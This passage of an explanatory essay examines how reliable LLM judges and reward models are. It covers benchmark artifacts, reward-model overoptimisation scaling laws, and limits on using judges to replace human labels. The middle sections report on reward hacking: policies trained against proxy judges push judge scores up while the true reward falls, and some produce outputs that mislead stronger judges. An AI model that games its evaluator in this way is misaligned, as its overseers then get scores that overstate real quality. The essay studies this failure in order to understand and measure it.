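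If judge benchmarks follow this precedent, their scores will overstate how well judges perform on unfamiliar material, but their rankings will be mostly right. Those rankings would be enough for a developer who only wants to pick the best judge.

However, repeating a benchmark's procedure also repeats the artifacts that the procedure creates. If new workers had written another SNLI from new captions, many would again have contradicted a caption by writing that someone was sleeping. The hypothesis-only classifier for MultiNLI lost less than two points on unfamiliar genres, so its cues carried over almost completely. A system that relied on them could easily have passed a replication. The replications of ImageNet and SQuAD are good evidence against overfitting to particular test items, but not against artifacts. SQuAD passed its replication even though sentences added to its passages could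 mislead the systems being tested.

The stability of the rankings also depends on how widely the models' scores vary. The ImageNet models scored between 21% and 83% on the original test, and the leaders still changed places. This matters for AI judges because developers mostly choose between those near the top. RewardBench 2 can't serve as a replication of RewardBench, because Malik and colleagues changed the prompts, the number of responses and the methods for producing them.

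The milder precedent therefore gives some reason to worry less about tuning to public test sets, but it doesn't remove the concern that scores reach the ceiling before the ability is secure. Two reward models of the same size illustrate that concern:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | RMGAP, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 64.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8% | 68.0% |

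RM-Bench tests whether a judge prefers a correct response in a plain style to a wrong one in an elaborate style. RMGAP, by Zhou and Li, tests whether the judge prefers different styles when the prompt calls for them. The newer model gained almost 23 points on RM-Bench but only about 3 on RMGAP. It had apparently learned to put correctness above style, but had not learned much about when a style is appropriate. The highest achievable score on RMGAP is unknown, because language models wrote its prompts and responses, but a score of 68% is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

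### When training exploits a judge's mistakes

A system that gave a wrong answer on an entailment test lost one point on a leaderboard. A reward model's mistakes can do more harm, because developers train other models to get high scores from it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels would have been too expensive, they used a large reward model in place of a human. They treated its scores as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then selected responses that the small models scored highly, or trained a model to produce such responses. The true reward rose at first and later fell, although the small models' scores kept rising.

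They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which indicates how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of KL, the gain in true reward from best-of-n follows the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α reflects how quickly the true reward rises at first and β how strongly the mistakes pull it back down. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the results are:

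| Responses per prompt (n) | KL | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Choosing from 60,000 responses gives a worse result than choosing from 1,000, because the larger set contains more bad responses that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for the results using sets of up to 1,000 responses, then used it to correctly predict the results for sets of up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the results also rose and then fell, but they followed a different formula. Larger reward models and more training data improved the results.

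In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data matters. If M is the number of comparisons behind a reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The logarithm arises because comparisons give information only about the responses in them, and M comparisons contain at most 2M responses. At best, the optimised model picks the best of those. If quality is normally distributed, the best of m random draws exceeds the average by about √(2 log m) standard deviations. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the limit by only about 41%. Allowing a larger K without more data brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

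The proof assumes that the quality of one response gives no information about another's, whereas real reward models generalise. But the formula also closely fitted experiments with real reward models (R² of 97–99%). So a developer who wants to know how hard to optimise against a reward model needs to know how much data it was trained on, which a benchmark score doesn't show.

A judge with a higher agreement score can also be the worse judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), who are not the RM-Bench team, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the source of true scores. They trained smaller judges to imitate it and then trained language models with those judges. In the table, agreement is corrected for chance, and 100 is perfect.

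| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | True score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | rose |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | rose |

The 4B judge with copied reasoning had the lowest agreement in the table, yet training with it raised the true score, while training with the judge that had the highest agreement eventually lowered it. This appears to support the idea that reasoning makes judges more robust, but the high scores came from outputs that misled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate benchmark. The small judges may have learned gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses when they copied its reasoning.

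### Better responses, same test

An entailment question, such as whether "there are animals outdoors" follows from a caption about two dogs, has the same answer every year, but the difficulty of judging AI responses changes as the responses change. Tan and colleagues gave this as a reason for building JudgeBench, since more sophisticated responses need stronger judges.

In experiments by Singh and colleagues, judges trained on weaker models' solutions lost 0.9 to 6.2 points of accuracy on stronger models' solutions. Further training on the stronger models' solutions gave more balanced results than training on either kind alone, so developers who notice that a judge has become less accurate on newer models can repair it.

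### When the judge is no better than the model it evaluates

Developers also use judges to estimate how often a new model answers correctly. The judge may be systematically too generous or too harsh, so a developer has people check a small sample and corrects for the difference:

estimate = judge's average on all responses + average of (true label − judge's verdict) on the checked responses

Suppose a judge accepts 85% of 10,000 responses. Of 200 responses that people also checked, it accepted 86%, but only 80% were correct. Subtracting that 6-point gap from 85% gives a corrected estimate of 79% correct.

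Can this procedure replace most of the human labels? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that it can't when the judge is no better than the model. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, then even unlimited free verdicts can multiply the value of the true labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

No other unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better. By their main theorem, ρ² is at most one half if the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score. The judge then reduces the number of true labels needed by a factor of at most 2, so a developer who would need 1,000 without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

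The reason is that a strong model makes few mistakes, and an equally fallible judge makes at least as many. Take 100 responses, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and four invented judges:

| Judge | Wrong responses it rejects | Right responses it rejects | Agreement | ρ² | Value of each true label multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.20 | 1.2 |
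| C | 0 | 0 | 90% | – | 1.0 |
| D | 10 | 2 | 98% | 0.81 | 5.4 |

Judge A finds every wrong response, but half of its rejections are mistaken, so people still have to check which ones. Judge C accepts everything, so it is useless despite its 90% agreement. Only judge D breaks the limit, because it makes far fewer mistakes than the model it judges.

Without the correction, a weak judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, model X answers the same 80 and 5 more correctly, and model Y answers the same 80 and 15 more correctly. If the judge's answers serve as the key, each model loses a point for every question it gets right and the judge gets wrong, so X scores 95 and Y scores 85.

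Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for real models on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and found that it was mostly below 2. It clearly exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B when a somewhat stronger judge reported probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts.

The theorem compares the judge's agreement rate to the model's score, which makes sense only if judging is about as hard as doing the task. Where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, a weaker model can be an excellent judge. The theorem is also only about estimating a model's average score, so it doesn't limit how useful a judge can be in best-of-n sampling or in training.

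### A ceiling made by the judge

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* that a judge's mistakes can also distort a benchmark for other models. They cleaned up Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and had five models attempt the 4,181 problems with a checkable final answer. Omni-Judge, a small model that came with the benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini each judged the models' answers against the reference answers.

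| Model | Accuracy according to Omni-Judge | Accuracy according to GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini ranked first when GPT-5 mini was the judge but third when Omni-Judge was. The two judges gave GPT-5 scores only about a point apart, but disagreed on 338 of its answers, or 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of those not caused by errors in the dataset. Most of its errors were failures to recognise that two expressions were equal, sometimes when they differed only in whether a fraction was simplified.

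If a judge rejects correct answers, even a perfect model can't reach 100%. Two models may then seem to have hit the same ceiling although one is better. The judges disagreed more on harder problems, so this effect should grow as benchmarks get harder.

The title overstates the result, however. Omni-Judge failed at comparing answers, and the study doesn't show that it was adequate before the models overtook it. GPT-5 mini is a smaller version of one of the models it judged, yet it was rarely wrong in the sampled disagreements. Judging is easier than solving when the judge has a reference answer, which is the exception that Dorner and colleagues allow for. The mathematicians didn't check answers on which both judges agreed, so GPT-5 mini may have made more mistakes than they found.

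A better judge doesn't fix bad reference answers. In 14 of the 100 disagreements, the problem or its reference answer was faulty. In one case, GPT-5 gave a more complete solution than the reference, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it had been told to trust the reference.

### Which premises stand

The RewardBench and RewardBench 2 test sets contain cues, though the known ones are weaker than SNLI's. RM-Bench has few simple cues. Nobody appears to have published the baseline needed to check JudgeBench for cues.

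The rest of the argument largely holds for reward models. They learn biases from preference data, their accuracy has often dropped when style favoured the wrong response, and they can improve greatly on one benchmark while remaining weak on another. They are also the judges most exposed to over-optimisation. The argument is weakest for best-of-n selection from a modest number of responses, because benchmark scores have predicted results fairly well there.

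Labels that researchers add as cues can sway prompted judges, but there is no good evidence that cues account for these judges' high benchmark scores. On tasks with checkable answers, their accuracy probably reflects real ability, since o3-mini's JudgeBench score rose with more reasoning on the same questions. On open-ended tasks, high accuracy is weaker evidence of ability, and the training experiments with copied reasoning are a reason not to assume that reasoning solves the problem.

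The claim that each new benchmark repeats the pattern is the least certain for both kinds of judge. Two domains of RewardBench 2 were close to their ceilings in its first published results, but that doesn't show that cues caused the high scores. Judges with a reference answer are the clearest exception to the whole argument, because they mainly need to recognise when two answers are equivalent, and their scores are as trustworthy as the answer key.
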